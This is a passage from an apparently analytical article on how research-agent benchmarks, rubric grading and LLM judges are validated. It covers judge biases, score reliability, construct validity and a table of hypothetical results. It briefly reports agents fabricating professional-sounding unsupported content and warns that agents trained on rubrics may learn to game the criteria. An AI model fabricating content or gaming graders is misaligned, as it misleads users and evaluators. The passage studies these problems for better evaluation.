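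The writers are called experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in each prompt's field. This may be good enough for consumer questions, but for a medical or legal report, a high score is weaker evidence that a practitioner would accept the work.

Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 or 5 mark essential content, and lower positive weights mark content that would improve an adequate report. Negative weights penalise faults such as false statements or digressions. The judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is the weighted sum of these verdicts, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

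Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and one serious fault weighted −4. A report that fully meets the first criterion, gets half credit on the second and misses the third scores 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 out of 10, or 65%. If it also contains the fault, its score falls to 25%.

Gemini's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Requirements the prompt left unstated and failures to combine information accounted for 45% to 50% of the unmet criteria. Sharma and colleagues blame fundamental limits in how the agents are built, and cite leading agents' scores of below 50% on DeepResearch Bench as support. But a RACE score of 50 means a report is as good as the reference, so it isn't comparable to meeting half of a rubric's criteria.

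Nine human graders checked the judges' verdicts. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was between 0.72 and 0.76 when the judge had two options (satisfied or not), and between 0.53 and 0.57 when it could also choose "partly". Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each verdict, so a judge can't do well by always giving the most common one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of the drop is due to the extra option, because random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts but 0.33 with three. Even allowing for this, the judges did worse with three options, closing about a third of the gap between guessing and perfect agreement, compared with about half with two.

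The wording of the criteria affected agreement more than the choice among the three judges tested. Adding a short example to each criterion raised two-option agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. The rewriting may have changed what the criteria required. Developers who generate rubrics automatically should therefore test them against human verdicts before using them.

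The weights can also come from the structure of the task. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* maps the steps needed to answer a question and passes weight back from each conclusion to the steps that support it. If two conclusions both rest on one piece of evidence, the evidence gets half the total weight and each conclusion gets a quarter. Each step has its own factual checkpoints, and each task has about 105 in total. A report's score doesn't depend on how good another report is. In a human review of 100 tasks, at least 99 rubrics passed every question about their quality, which could reflect lenient reviewing as well as good rubrics.

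### Checklists and a list of failure types

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) combined RACE and FACT with a checklist in a benchmark called FINDER. Seven experts rewrote the 100 DeepResearch Bench prompts to specify things like length, scope and format. Experts then wrote five checklist items for each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed vague or irrelevant ones, leaving 419.

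The checklist and RACE ranked the agents differently. Tongyi Deep Research came last of the 13 entries on RACE, with 30.1, but second on the checklist, passing 67.5% of the items. Gemini's agent came first on RACE and fourth on the checklist. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.32, or 0.62 without Tongyi. With so few entries these figures are very uncertain, but they give little reason to treat the two scores as interchangeable. The rankings may differ because a thin report can include every requested item and still compare poorly with a fuller reference report.

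FACT gave strange results on FINDER's longer prompts. Perplexity's citation accuracy fell from 90% on DeepResearch Bench to 5% on FINDER, yet its effective citations hardly changed, at 29 per report. If both figures were right, each FINDER report would have contained over 500 cited statements. The OPPO team suggest that harder prompts explain the lower scores in general, but a fault in the citation checker or an error in the table seems more likely here.

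The team also used about 1,000 reports to develop DEFT, a list of 14 types of failure. Five language models labelled problems in the reports, the team merged the labels over several rounds, and experts refined the categories. The most common failure, at 19% of the total, was inventing professional-sounding content without support. The OPPO team call this "strategic content fabrication", though a finished report can't show whether the agent had any strategy. The next most common, at 16%, was failing to gather enough information.

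DEFT can help developers decide what to fix, but its scores are easier to misread than plain failure counts would be. If E of 100 reports contain a given kind of failure, the score is 100 × cos(E × 0.9°). The cosine falls slowly at first, so Gemini's score of 89.8 for reasoning means that 29 reports had reasoning failures, not 10 as a reader might assume. Kimi K2's score of 20.3 for writing means that 87 reports had writing failures.

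Agreement between four experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash was high on the checklist. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.80 for one agent's reports and 0.87 for another's. The short, concrete items probably helped, but Gemini had already removed the items it classified as ambiguous, which may also have raised agreement.

### What influences an LLM judge?

Results from one set of reports may not apply to another. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 200 reports from DeepResearch Bench and 640 new ones that kept their tables and page layout. (This is a different team from the ones behind Bathys and BrowseComp-Plus.) The table shows how often each judge matched the experts' preference between two reports. Judges also had to recognise ties, so random guessing would probably score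 well below 50%.

| Judge | DeepResearch Bench, no criteria | DeepResearch Bench, with criteria | New reports, no criteria | New reports, with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 69% | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 71% | 36% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max | 55% | 71% | 43% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 72% | 44% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60% | 71% | 51% | 56% |

On DeepResearch Bench, criteria made a small, old model almost as good as the best judges. They helped less on the new reports, where no judge in the table scored above 57%. When judges compared the content of scientific surveys, adding criteria lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33% to 20%. So a judge's agreement figure on DeepResearch Bench is weak support for using that judge elsewhere.

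Model judges' preference for longer answers seems to have become a smaller problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgements from 21 models and measured a length bias below 0.011 for each, whereas studies from 2023 had reported large effects. But Chen and colleagues note that most tests of judges use answers of a few hundred tokens, while the research reports in their own test average over 10,000. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from Gemini's and OpenAI's agents tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28. Length would account for only 6% to 8% of the variation in scores, and some of that is legitimate because a longer report can satisfy more criteria. Sharma and colleagues point out that separating this effect from bias would take an experiment that changes the length of a report but not its information.

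Style is a more serious concern. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that formatting such as headings and bullet points can decide a judge's preference even when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style biases ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* gives examples of errors in grading research reports. One Gemini judge preferred a report for details such as a "60.82% power reduction", even though it noted that the citations might not be real. The report had no citations. Another judge dismissed a genuine record as fabricated because it didn't recognize it, but didn't object to the same number in the competing report. Mistakes about structure and breadth made up about 19% of the errors on Chinese research reports and under 2% on English scientific ones, where gaps in knowledge and misjudged sources were more common.

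Judges may also favour models from their own family. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists an effect of 10% to 25% and recommends using a judge from a different developer. This is a concern for RACE, where the reference reports, the judge and the top-scoring system all came from Gemini. It is somewhat reassuring that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini, when used as the judge instead, agreed with the experts almost as often as Gemini did (both about 71%). But those tests still used Gemini's reports as the references, so they can't show whether the references favour reports that resemble them.

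Replacing the judge tends to change scores more than rankings. In *FinReasoning* (2026), a test of financial research reports, scores from two judges from different developers correlated at about 0.94, although one judge was consistently stricter. The paper concludes that rankings are stable, which is true for agents far apart in quality. But if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.94 means the judges would order roughly one in nine pairs of agents differently. These would mostly be agents with close scores, whose order matters most at the top of a leaderboard.

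Repeating the same judgement doesn't reveal these faults. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes random variation in a judge's verdicts from a preference for the first answer, sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, and disagreement between judges. *Reliability without Validity* found that judges that give the same verdict every time often strongly favour one position. In RACE, swapping the positions of the report and the reference lowered agreement with experts only slightly, from 71.3% to 69.6%. Since every agent's report appears in the same position, this bias should have little effect on the ranking.

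*DeepResearch RewardBench* recommends a panel of judges from several model families, so that their weaknesses partly cancel. A panel helps only as far as its members make different mistakes, which is why *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability. A panel can also do worse than a good single judge. Caban cites a test on tool-using agents in which three models together had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.43 with people, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 0.84 between two people.

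### Do grading errors multiply or average out?

A judge using a rubric must give dozens of verdicts, each of which may be wrong. Caban's calculation, described earlier, multiplies the losses from choosing tasks, simulating users and grading. For grading, it uses the judge's agreement with a suitable reference.

Errors compound when every step has to succeed. FACT has to extract the statement correctly, download the right page and judge correctly whether the page supports the statement. If, to use invented rates, these steps worked 95%, 95% and 90% of the time and failed independently, all three would work for about 81% of statements. Errors compound in the same way in any benchmark that counts a report as a success only if it meets every criterion.

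*ResearchRubrics* averages its verdicts instead. Suppose a judge gets a quarter of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong, at random and equally often in each direction. With 26 equally weighted criteria, about the average for a prompt, the chance that all the verdicts are right is less than one in a thousand. But the random error in the report's score has a standard deviation of only about 8.5 points. For the average score over all 2,593 criteria, the standard deviation is less than one point.

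These random errors also pull scores towards 50%. An agent that really satisfies a share p of the criteria would have an expected score of

0.25 + 0.5p

Agents that satisfy 80% and 60% of the criteria would score 65% and 55%. The measured difference would be half the real one, though the better agent would usually still rank higher.

Averaging works less well when a judge's errors are related. If a confident opening makes the judge more generous throughout a report, adding criteria doesn't remove the effect. For n criteria whose errors have an average correlation of c, the effective number of independent criteria is

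n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

If the correlation between criteria is just 0.1, 26 criteria are equivalent to about 7.4 independent ones, and the random error in one report's score rises from 8.5 to about 16 points. A bias towards an agent's usual style is worse, because it affects every report that agent writes and adding tasks to the benchmark doesn't reduce it.

Caban treats the product as an upper limit on an evaluation's validity. Besides assuming independence, this can make an evaluation look worse than it is. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with the true quality can be as high as the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.75 allows a correlation of up to 0.87. The three factors are also different kinds of quantity, so their product is hard to interpret.

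Caban applied the model to five benchmark configurations but couldn't calculate a total for any of them. Three of the benchmarks use fixed rules to grade, so there is no second grader to agree with, and nobody has published the relevant agreement figure for the fourth, WebArena. Report benchmarks suit this part of the analysis better because people can grade the same reports as the judge, but the necessary statistics are often missing. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, Caban found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. The papers were not a random sample, so the share in the whole field may be different.

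### What rubrics make visible

The best argument for rubrics is that they let people see what they disagree about. Two graders who give a report 6 and 8 out of 10 can't tell from the scores why they differ. With a rubric, they might find that one thought the report had explained a treatment's side effects and the other didn't. They can then reread the passage or rewrite the criterion. A reader who thinks a criterion is unreasonable can remove it and recalculate every agent's score.

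A rubric can also separate serious failures from minor ones. Sharma and colleagues note that a score of 60% may mean that an agent misses essential content or merely leaves out desirable extras. A buyer can look at the essential criteria alone, which isn't possible with a single overall mark.

Auditing is only useful if the auditors check the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. When Caban had three language models classify the 55 papers and quote their evidence, 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the papers. Software can easily catch such errors by searching for each quotation in the source.

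The same exercise suggests that rubric writers can make grading more reliable by asking about specific facts. The three models and Caban largely agreed on which agreement statistic a paper reported (an alpha of 0.83), a fact printed in the paper. They agreed much less on whether the paper had used it properly (0.54), since that requires judgement. But a rubric made up only of factual questions would leave out much of what makes a report insightful, and so would be an example of construct underrepresentation in Messick's sense.

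### Training agents on rubrics

Developers can use rubrics to train agents on tasks without answer keys, but the agents may learn to satisfy the rubric without doing better research. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which a research agent searches for facts, requirements and common mistakes related to a prompt, then turns them into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. One criterion might require a report to cover at least two efficient versions of a technique, and another might forbid a particular false claim.

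The model in training then writes four responses to the prompt. A judge checks each response against every criterion, and the reward R is the share it meets. The training signal for response i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the four rewards) / (their standard deviation)

As with Bathys, training reinforces the responses that do better than the group's average.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a grading error. Suppose there are ten criteria, and three responses meet five of them while a fourth meets six. The fourth response's signal is 1.73, the same as if it had met all ten. One mistaken verdict can therefore affect training as much as a large real improvement. Random mistakes should mostly cancel over many prompts, but if a judge regularly gives credit for a keyword, training will reinforce use of that keyword.

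Rubrics can also lose their value as evidence once agents train on them. An untrained agent may mention a treatment's side effects because it researched the treatment thoroughly, but an agent that has learned that rubrics reward mentioning them may do so every time, with or without the research. Mei and colleagues argue that criteria written without any research tend to cover general qualities such as clarity and coherence. Training on those would improve presentation first. Mei and colleagues' own criteria all count equally, so a dangerous error may lower the score no more than a missing detail.

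Still, the method produced large gains from little data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with 1,000 prompts and rubrics written by GPT-5 scored 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench, 3.2 points above the best comparable model. Perplexity's commercial agent scored 42.3 in the original 2025 results, though the comparison is loose because the small model used a simulated search service. But the result suggests that, like BrowseComp, report benchmarks can saturate quickly once developers train on the same form of grading.

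Some of the results suggest that the model learned more than how to score well with a judge. The version that wrote its own rubrics for the first round of training did better than the version trained on GPT-5's rubrics on multiple-choice science and knowledge tests, which have answer keys. But it did worse on research tasks and needed two more rounds to recover. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether the model's reports became more useful. A more direct check would be to have people who never saw the training rubrics write new criteria for the same prompts, then compare the model's gains on the two sets of criteria.

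## How can a combined score for search, synthesis and writing be validated?

A report that scores 70% may have excellent sources and a poor explanation of them, or the reverse. A rubric shows which criteria the report met, but not which abilities the total depends on. Evaluators can investigate this with a sequence of tests, each of which could produce evidence against the benchmark's validity.

| Test | What evaluators do | Result that counts against the score |
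|---|---|---|
| Content | Compare the tasks and criteria with real requests and expert work | Common needs are missing, or including them changes the ranking |
| Separation | Hold the evidence fixed and change the writer, then the reverse | A "search" score barely changes when the evidence gets much worse |
| Altered reports | Plant known faults in finished reports | The grade stays the same, or rises with padding |
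| Reliability | Repeat the test with other tasks, runs and judges | The ranking depends on which judge graded the reports |
| Agreement between methods | Compare each part of the score with human ratings of each ability | The "search" score follows human ratings of writing more closely than human ratings of search |

### Do the tasks match what people need?

A benchmark's makers first have to state what they want to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. So about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition.

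About half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) presented evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, though this could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Roughly a third compared the benchmark with similar ones, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Under 10% used complete real-world tasks. These shares are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 after correction for chance). The review also left out recent papers and benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it covers few of the tests that developers now use for research agents.

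To check whether benchmark tasks represent real use, evaluators can mix them with a sample of real requests and have people sort them all into categories without knowing which are real. Du and colleagues matched the topics of DeepResearch Bench to those of real queries, but a benchmark can cover the right topics and still have the wrong proportions of lookups and recommendations.

Evaluators can then reweight the scores to match real requests and see whether the ranking changes. Suppose agent A scores 80% on lookups and 50% on recommendations, while agent B scores 70% and 65%. If lookups make up 80% of the benchmark, A leads by 74% to 69%. If lookups make up only 40% of real requests, reweighting puts B ahead by 67% to 62%. Real requests are an imperfect standard, though, because people may not ask for things they expect an agent to do badly.

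The grading criteria need a similar check. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derived its criteria from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, sorted into 99 types. For each type, language models extracted the questions that analysts regularly address. For an oil producer, one question is which capabilities give it an advantage over named competitors, and whether that advantage can last.

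A typical report covered only 54% of the questions for its type. The team rescored ten agents using only the questions covered by the expert report behind each task. About 80% of pairs of agents kept the same order as under the full rubric, compared with about 90% for random sets of questions of the same size. A rubric taken from one expert's report therefore partly measures how closely an agent's choices resemble that expert's. Ten reports together covered 96% of the questions. But questions found this way reflect what analysts usually write about, which may not be what their clients most need.

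### Separating search from synthesis and writing

Liu and colleagues provide a good example of scoring retrieval separately from the answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus because people have labelled which documents in its corpus contain enough information to derive each answer. They call a wrong answer a retrieval gap if the agent never retrieved such a document, and a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one. An LLM judge decides only whether the answer is correct, so it doesn't have to infer why an agent failed.

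All six agents used the same scaffold and search engine. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the failures for five of them and 48% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost the same accuracy, 69.2% and 68.6%, but retrieval gaps made up a larger share of DeepSeek's failures. Their developers couldn't tell from the overall score that they should work on different things.

These shares depend on how evaluators treat unfinished runs. Kimi K2.6 gave no answer on 16.5% of the questions. Without those runs, retrieval gaps fall from 48% to 24% of its failures.

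A utilization gap isn't always a reasoning failure either. A document counts as retrieved once it appears in the search results, but the agent sees only the first 512 tokens unless it opens the document. The agents opened fewer than four documents per question on average, so they may sometimes never have seen the passage with the answer. Nearly a fifth of Kimi's wrong answers were spelled much like the correct one. Liu and colleagues treat these as easily fixed formatting problems, but two similar names can belong to different people.

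To test synthesis alone, Liu and colleagues removed the search tool and gave GPT-4o the relevant documents. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 got 93.5% in the similar test described earlier. Scores this high leave little room for the benchmark to distinguish models by their skill at synthesis.

Report benchmarks need a more complex version of this experiment because the writing also affects the score. Evaluators could save the passages each agent collected, then have each model write a report from each collection. The scores in this example are invented.

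| Evidence | Model A writes | Model B writes |
|---|---|---|
| Collected by agent A | 70 | 62 |
| Collected by agent B | 66 | 58 |

When each agent uses its own evidence, agent A scores 70 and agent B scores 58. Changing the writer moves the score by 8 points and changing the evidence moves it by 4, so two-thirds of A's lead comes from how it uses the evidence. It would be misleading to call A the better searcher based on the 12-point lead.

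What a model does with the evidence still includes both synthesis and writing. To separate them, evaluators could also give every model the same list of conclusions to turn into prose. Differences between the resulting reports would then come mainly from writing.

This design is less realistic than ordinary research. Agents often notice a gap while drafting and search again for what is missing, which they can't do with a fixed collection. The experiment therefore measures search, synthesis and writing separately and could miss an agent's skill at moving between them.

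Scoring retrieval directly is also harder for reports, because nobody has a complete list of the sources that a good report could use. Liu and colleagues had no such list when they repeated their study on the open web, so they used an LLM to judge whether each agent had gathered enough facts. They found that retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of failures. But these figures depend on how the LLM judged what was enough, while the BrowseComp-Plus figures rest on human labels.

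### Altering reports on purpose

Evaluators can also take a finished report, change one thing, and grade it again. If a benchmark gives a separate score for each ability, a well-chosen change should move one score and leave the others roughly the same.

| Change to the report | Use of sources | Synthesis | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a citation with a related page that doesn't support the claim | Falls | Same | Same |
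| Replace a conclusion with one that the report's own evidence contradicts | Same | Falls | Same |
| Repeat several paragraphs in different words | Same | Same | Falls |
| Change a figure so that it contradicts the cited page | Falls | Same, unless a conclusion depends on it | Same |

Some benchmarks can't respond to some of these changes by design. RACE, for example, ignores citations, so a false one can't lower its score.

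Wang and colleagues altered 30 reports in two ways. In one, they deleted every passage that addressed a particular analytical question. On the 27 questions they could analyse, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores on questions that shared no deleted text changed by only about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges regraded an unaltered report. This is good evidence that the rubric responds to missing analysis and not just to a shorter report. Still, the score for the affected question didn't fall in seven cases with one judge and five with the other.

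In the other kind of change, they made reports 40% longer with irrelevant text, or duplicated existing paragraphs. Neither produced a detectable gain. But with only 30 reports, the experiment could rule out only gains of more than about 3 points, and the top two agents are 2 points apart. Irrelevant text is also easy to ignore. A harder test would use fluent, on-topic padding that adds no information, because that is closer to what an agent might learn to write.

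Evaluators have to decide in advance how each change to a report should affect the score. Padding should not change Wang and colleagues' main score, which measures completeness, but it should lower a score for overall quality. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing LLM judges, left changes in length out of one set of tests because the rubric rewarded depth, which can require more text. In those tests, the judge reacted to unmet requirements but completely missed violations of the required format.

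Planted errors need checking too. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested automatic reviewers on 74 scientific papers into which a language model had inserted errors. The team checked 40 of the errors by hand and found that 33 were real, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. A perfect reviewer would therefore appear to miss some of them. Evaluators should also have the judge grade an unaltered copy of each report, because a judge that objects to everything would catch every planted error.

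A related test changes the rubric but not the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations. A judge that follows the rubric should then reverse its verdicts, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. The grading of research reports seems open to the same problem, since *DeepResearch RewardBench* attributes 63.5% of the judging errors it classified to grading on features outside the rubric.

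### Splitting the variation in a score

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from each part of the test. Only some of this variation can distort a ranking of agents. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, a judge that is equally strict with every agent shifts all the scores without changing their order, but one that is stricter with some agents than with others can change it.

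The next table uses invented variances for grades out of 100. Each agent writes one report on each of 100 tasks, and one judge grades every report.

| Source of variation | Variance in a single grade | Error in an agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between agents | 16 | None; this is what the test should detect |
| Some tasks are harder for every agent | 180 | None; every agent does the same tasks |
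| Agents are suited to different tasks | 100 | 100/100 = 1.0 |
| Luck in a particular run | 60 | 60/100 = 0.6 |
| The judge favours some agents | 4 | 4/1 = 4.0 |
| Other inconsistency in grading | 40 | 40/100 = 0.4 |

The errors add up to 6.0, so the reliability of the ranking is 16/(16 + 6), or 0.73. The judge's favouritism makes up only 1% of the variance in single grades but two-thirds of the error in the averages, because adding tasks doesn't reduce it. In general, with t tasks, r runs per task and j judges, the reliability is

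A / (A + AT/t + R/(tr) + AJ/j + E/(trj))

where A is the variance between agents, AT comes from agents being suited to different tasks, R from luck in the run, AJ from judges favouring some agents, and E from other inconsistency. Doubling the number of tasks raises the reliability to 0.76, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.80. Adding a second judge and keeping the 100 tasks gives 0.81.

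*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found the same effect in 350,000 grades of chatbot answers. For a single judge drawn from a varied group of nine, reliability on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the judge graded. With six current judges, the limit was 0.80.

Changing the grading method helped more than adding questions. When judges compared two answers directly instead of scoring them one at a time, the limit rose to 0.99. But direct comparison introduced a different bias, with an answer winning 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first. These numbers may not apply to research reports, which are much longer than chat answers, but the reason for the limit still applies.

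Repeated grading by one judge can't rule out errors that the judge makes consistently, even when the results are stable. In *MiroEval*, the ranking of four agents stayed the same across three rounds of grading, and the overall scores had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues used two judges from different developers. One gave scores 8 points lower on average, but the two disagreed on the order of only three of the 45 pairs of agents.

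For agents, evaluators also have to decide whether they are ranking models or complete systems. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including GAIA, AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web. Rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. In the same data, rankings of the models themselves, across different scaffolds, had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. Adding more similar tasks, however many, would raise these by at most 0.10, because few scaffolds had been tested. A leaderboard that reliably ranks finished agents can therefore be unreliable for choosing a model to build on.

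Variation between runs is easier to measure, but the usual statistic can mislead. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) at the search company You.com ran agents 64 times on each GAIA question. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from differences between questions instead of between runs. On GAIA's hardest level, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. They interpret the higher figure as a sign of greater consistency.

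But GPT-5's score on those 26 questions probably varies more from run to run than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% correctly, so its score had little room to vary. The reported figures imply a standard deviation for a single run of about 4 points for GPT-4o and about 6 for GPT-5, which answered 44.2% correctly. Reliability reports should therefore give the spread of the final score as well as the intraclass correlation.

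### Is the search score really a writing score?

Once the scores are reasonably reliable, evaluators can check whether different methods of measuring the same ability give similar results. The standard tool is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. It contains the correlations among scores for several abilities ("traits"), each measured by several methods.

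In a hypothetical study of 40 agents, an LLM judge uses a rubric to give each agent one score for search and another for writing. One group of people also rates search, seeing only each agent's queries and sources, so good prose can't influence them. Another group rates the writing. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| Pair of scores | If the rubric measures search | If the rubric mostly measures writing |
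|---|---|---|
| Search (rubric) and search (human) | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Writing (rubric) and writing (human) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Search (rubric) and writing (rubric) | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Search (human) and writing (human) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Search (rubric) and writing (human) | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Writing (rubric) and search (human) | 0.30 | 0.35 |

In the right-hand column, the rubric's search score mostly measures writing. It has a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings of writing and 0.85 with the rubric's own writing score, but only 0.40 with human ratings of search.

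Evaluators can confirm this by asking how well the rubric predicts human search ratings among agents that write equally well. The partial correlation estimates this:

(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the rubric's search score and human search ratings, r₂ is the correlation between the rubric's search score and human writing ratings, and r₃ is the correlation between the two human ratings. The result is 0.72 for the left-hand column and 0.16 for the right-hand column.

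Campbell and Fiske set three criteria for two measures of the same ability. The measures must agree more than they would by chance, more than measures of different abilities that use different methods, and more than measures of different abilities that use the same method. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies these criteria to language models that imitate users with particular personalities. In 360 checks, 99% met the first criterion but only 68% met all three, so testing only the first would have missed nearly all of the failures.

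*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a pattern like the right-hand column in scores for 17 summarisation systems. A GPT-4 judge's coherence scores correlated at 0.75 with experts' ratings of both fluency and relevance, but at only 0.65 with their ratings of coherence. With 17 systems, the difference could be due to chance, and current judges may do better. The experts also had trouble keeping the qualities apart, so human ratings are not automatically a clean standard. Each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.71, close to the 0.69 to 0.81 between different experts' ratings of coherence.

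Agreement between benchmarks has the same weakness if nobody checks whether they disagree where they should. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates a benchmark more highly if it ranks models in the same order as others in its field. Its "knowledge and understanding" group includes a test of emotional intelligence, which agreed with the rest of the group about as well as most of the mathematics tests agreed with each other. The simplest explanation is that larger models did better on everything, since the 11 models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Comparing the emotional intelligence test with the mathematics tests would have helped check this.

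### Why these tests are hard to carry out

The matrix needs many agents for its correlations to be precise. With 40 agents, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.86. With 10, the interval is about 0.23 to 0.94, which is too wide to distinguish the two columns of the invented table.

Many agents also share a base model or were trained on similar data, so they provide less information than the same number of independent agents would. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) addressed this by choosing 114 models so that no two had a correlation of 0.8 or more in which questions they got right. It used multiple-choice and preference tests, where adding a model is cheap. Running 114 research agents on 100 report tasks would mean producing and grading 11,400 long reports.

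Search and writing may also improve together, because a stronger base model helps with both. If their true correlation across agents is 0.9, the matrix can hardly separate them, however good the rubric is. An experiment can separate them by changing only the search engine. BrowseComp-Plus ran the same models with a good search engine and a poor one, and evaluators could do the same and grade the reports. With the poor engine, the search score should fall while the writing score stays about the same. This requires far fewer agents than the matrix, because each model is compared with itself.

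Expert time may be the biggest obstacle. If three experts each spent an hour on every report from 40 agents on 20 tasks, they would need 2,400 hours, and rating the searches would take more. Even careful benchmarks use much less expert time. To check the grading in Wang and colleagues' study, the first author, a finance graduate student, made 300 decisions. The student's chance-corrected agreement with the two LLM judges was 0.49 and 0.43, compared with 0.71 between the judges. The sample contained an unusually large share of cases on which the judges disagreed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to want independent experts.

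Evaluators with a small budget should probably start with altered reports and a second judge, because both can expose serious faults using existing reports. The matrix is worth the expense mainly when a benchmark's makers want people to rely on separate scores for search and writing.

### Should a benchmark report one overall score?

A single score makes it easier for a buyer to choose one agent. It can also be more stable than the scores it combines. In MiroEval's repeated grading, the overall scores barely changed, but one agent's factuality score ranged from 70.0 to 73.7. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of an ability separately, but accept that combining several measures can help when none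 is adequate alone.

The main objection to a combined score is that a stable total can hide large disagreements between judges on its components. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), two judges graded the same set of reports. GPT-5.2 scored them 16 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on one component and 11 points higher on another, but these differences nearly cancelled out, and the totals were 37.1 and 36.8.

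A total may also be reliable because it leaves out what is hard to grade. Wang and colleagues' completeness score doesn't check whether a report's facts or reasoning are correct. They tried to grade reasoning with ten general rules, but the judges' median agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.16. One judge flagged 341 cases where a report had dropped its source's qualifications, the other flagged 25, and only eight cases were the same. Excluding these grades from the total was sensible, but it lets a thorough report with bad arguments score well.

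The weights are also hard to validate because they depend on what the user values. Suppose agent A scores 80 for search and 60 for writing, and agent B scores 60 and 85. With equal weights, B wins by 72.5 to 70. If search counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 74 to 67.5. Neither set of weights is wrong, because users have different needs. A bank's analysts might rewrite the whole report and care mostly about the sources, whereas a small business might need a report it can use as it is.

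The best compromise is probably to report the separate scores first, then add a total with its weights stated so that users can change them. *DeepWeb-Bench* similarly gives an overall score along with scores for each capability. Benchmark makers could also test a range of reasonable weights and decline to rank two agents whose order depends on the weights chosen. A minimum standard makes more sense than a weight for faults that good writing shouldn't offset, such as invented sources.

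## Do benchmark scores predict usefulness in real work?

Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict an outcome outside the test. Like the block-moving test described earlier, a puzzle benchmark such as BrowseComp could help buyers choose an agent even if it doesn't resemble the job, as long as the agents that score highest on it also produce the most useful work.

To test whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, researchers need a separate measure of usefulness, called an outside criterion. One option is expert acceptance, or whether a professional would be willing to hand the agent's report to a client. This is close to what buyers want, but expert time is expensive and experts disagree. User preference is much cheaper to collect, but users may prefer a report because they haven't noticed its mistakes. Time saved is informative only if researchers subtract the time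 people spend checking and redoing the agent's work. The ultimate criterion is whether decisions based on the reports turn out right, but that can take years to learn and depends partly on luck.

### A benchmark of consulting work

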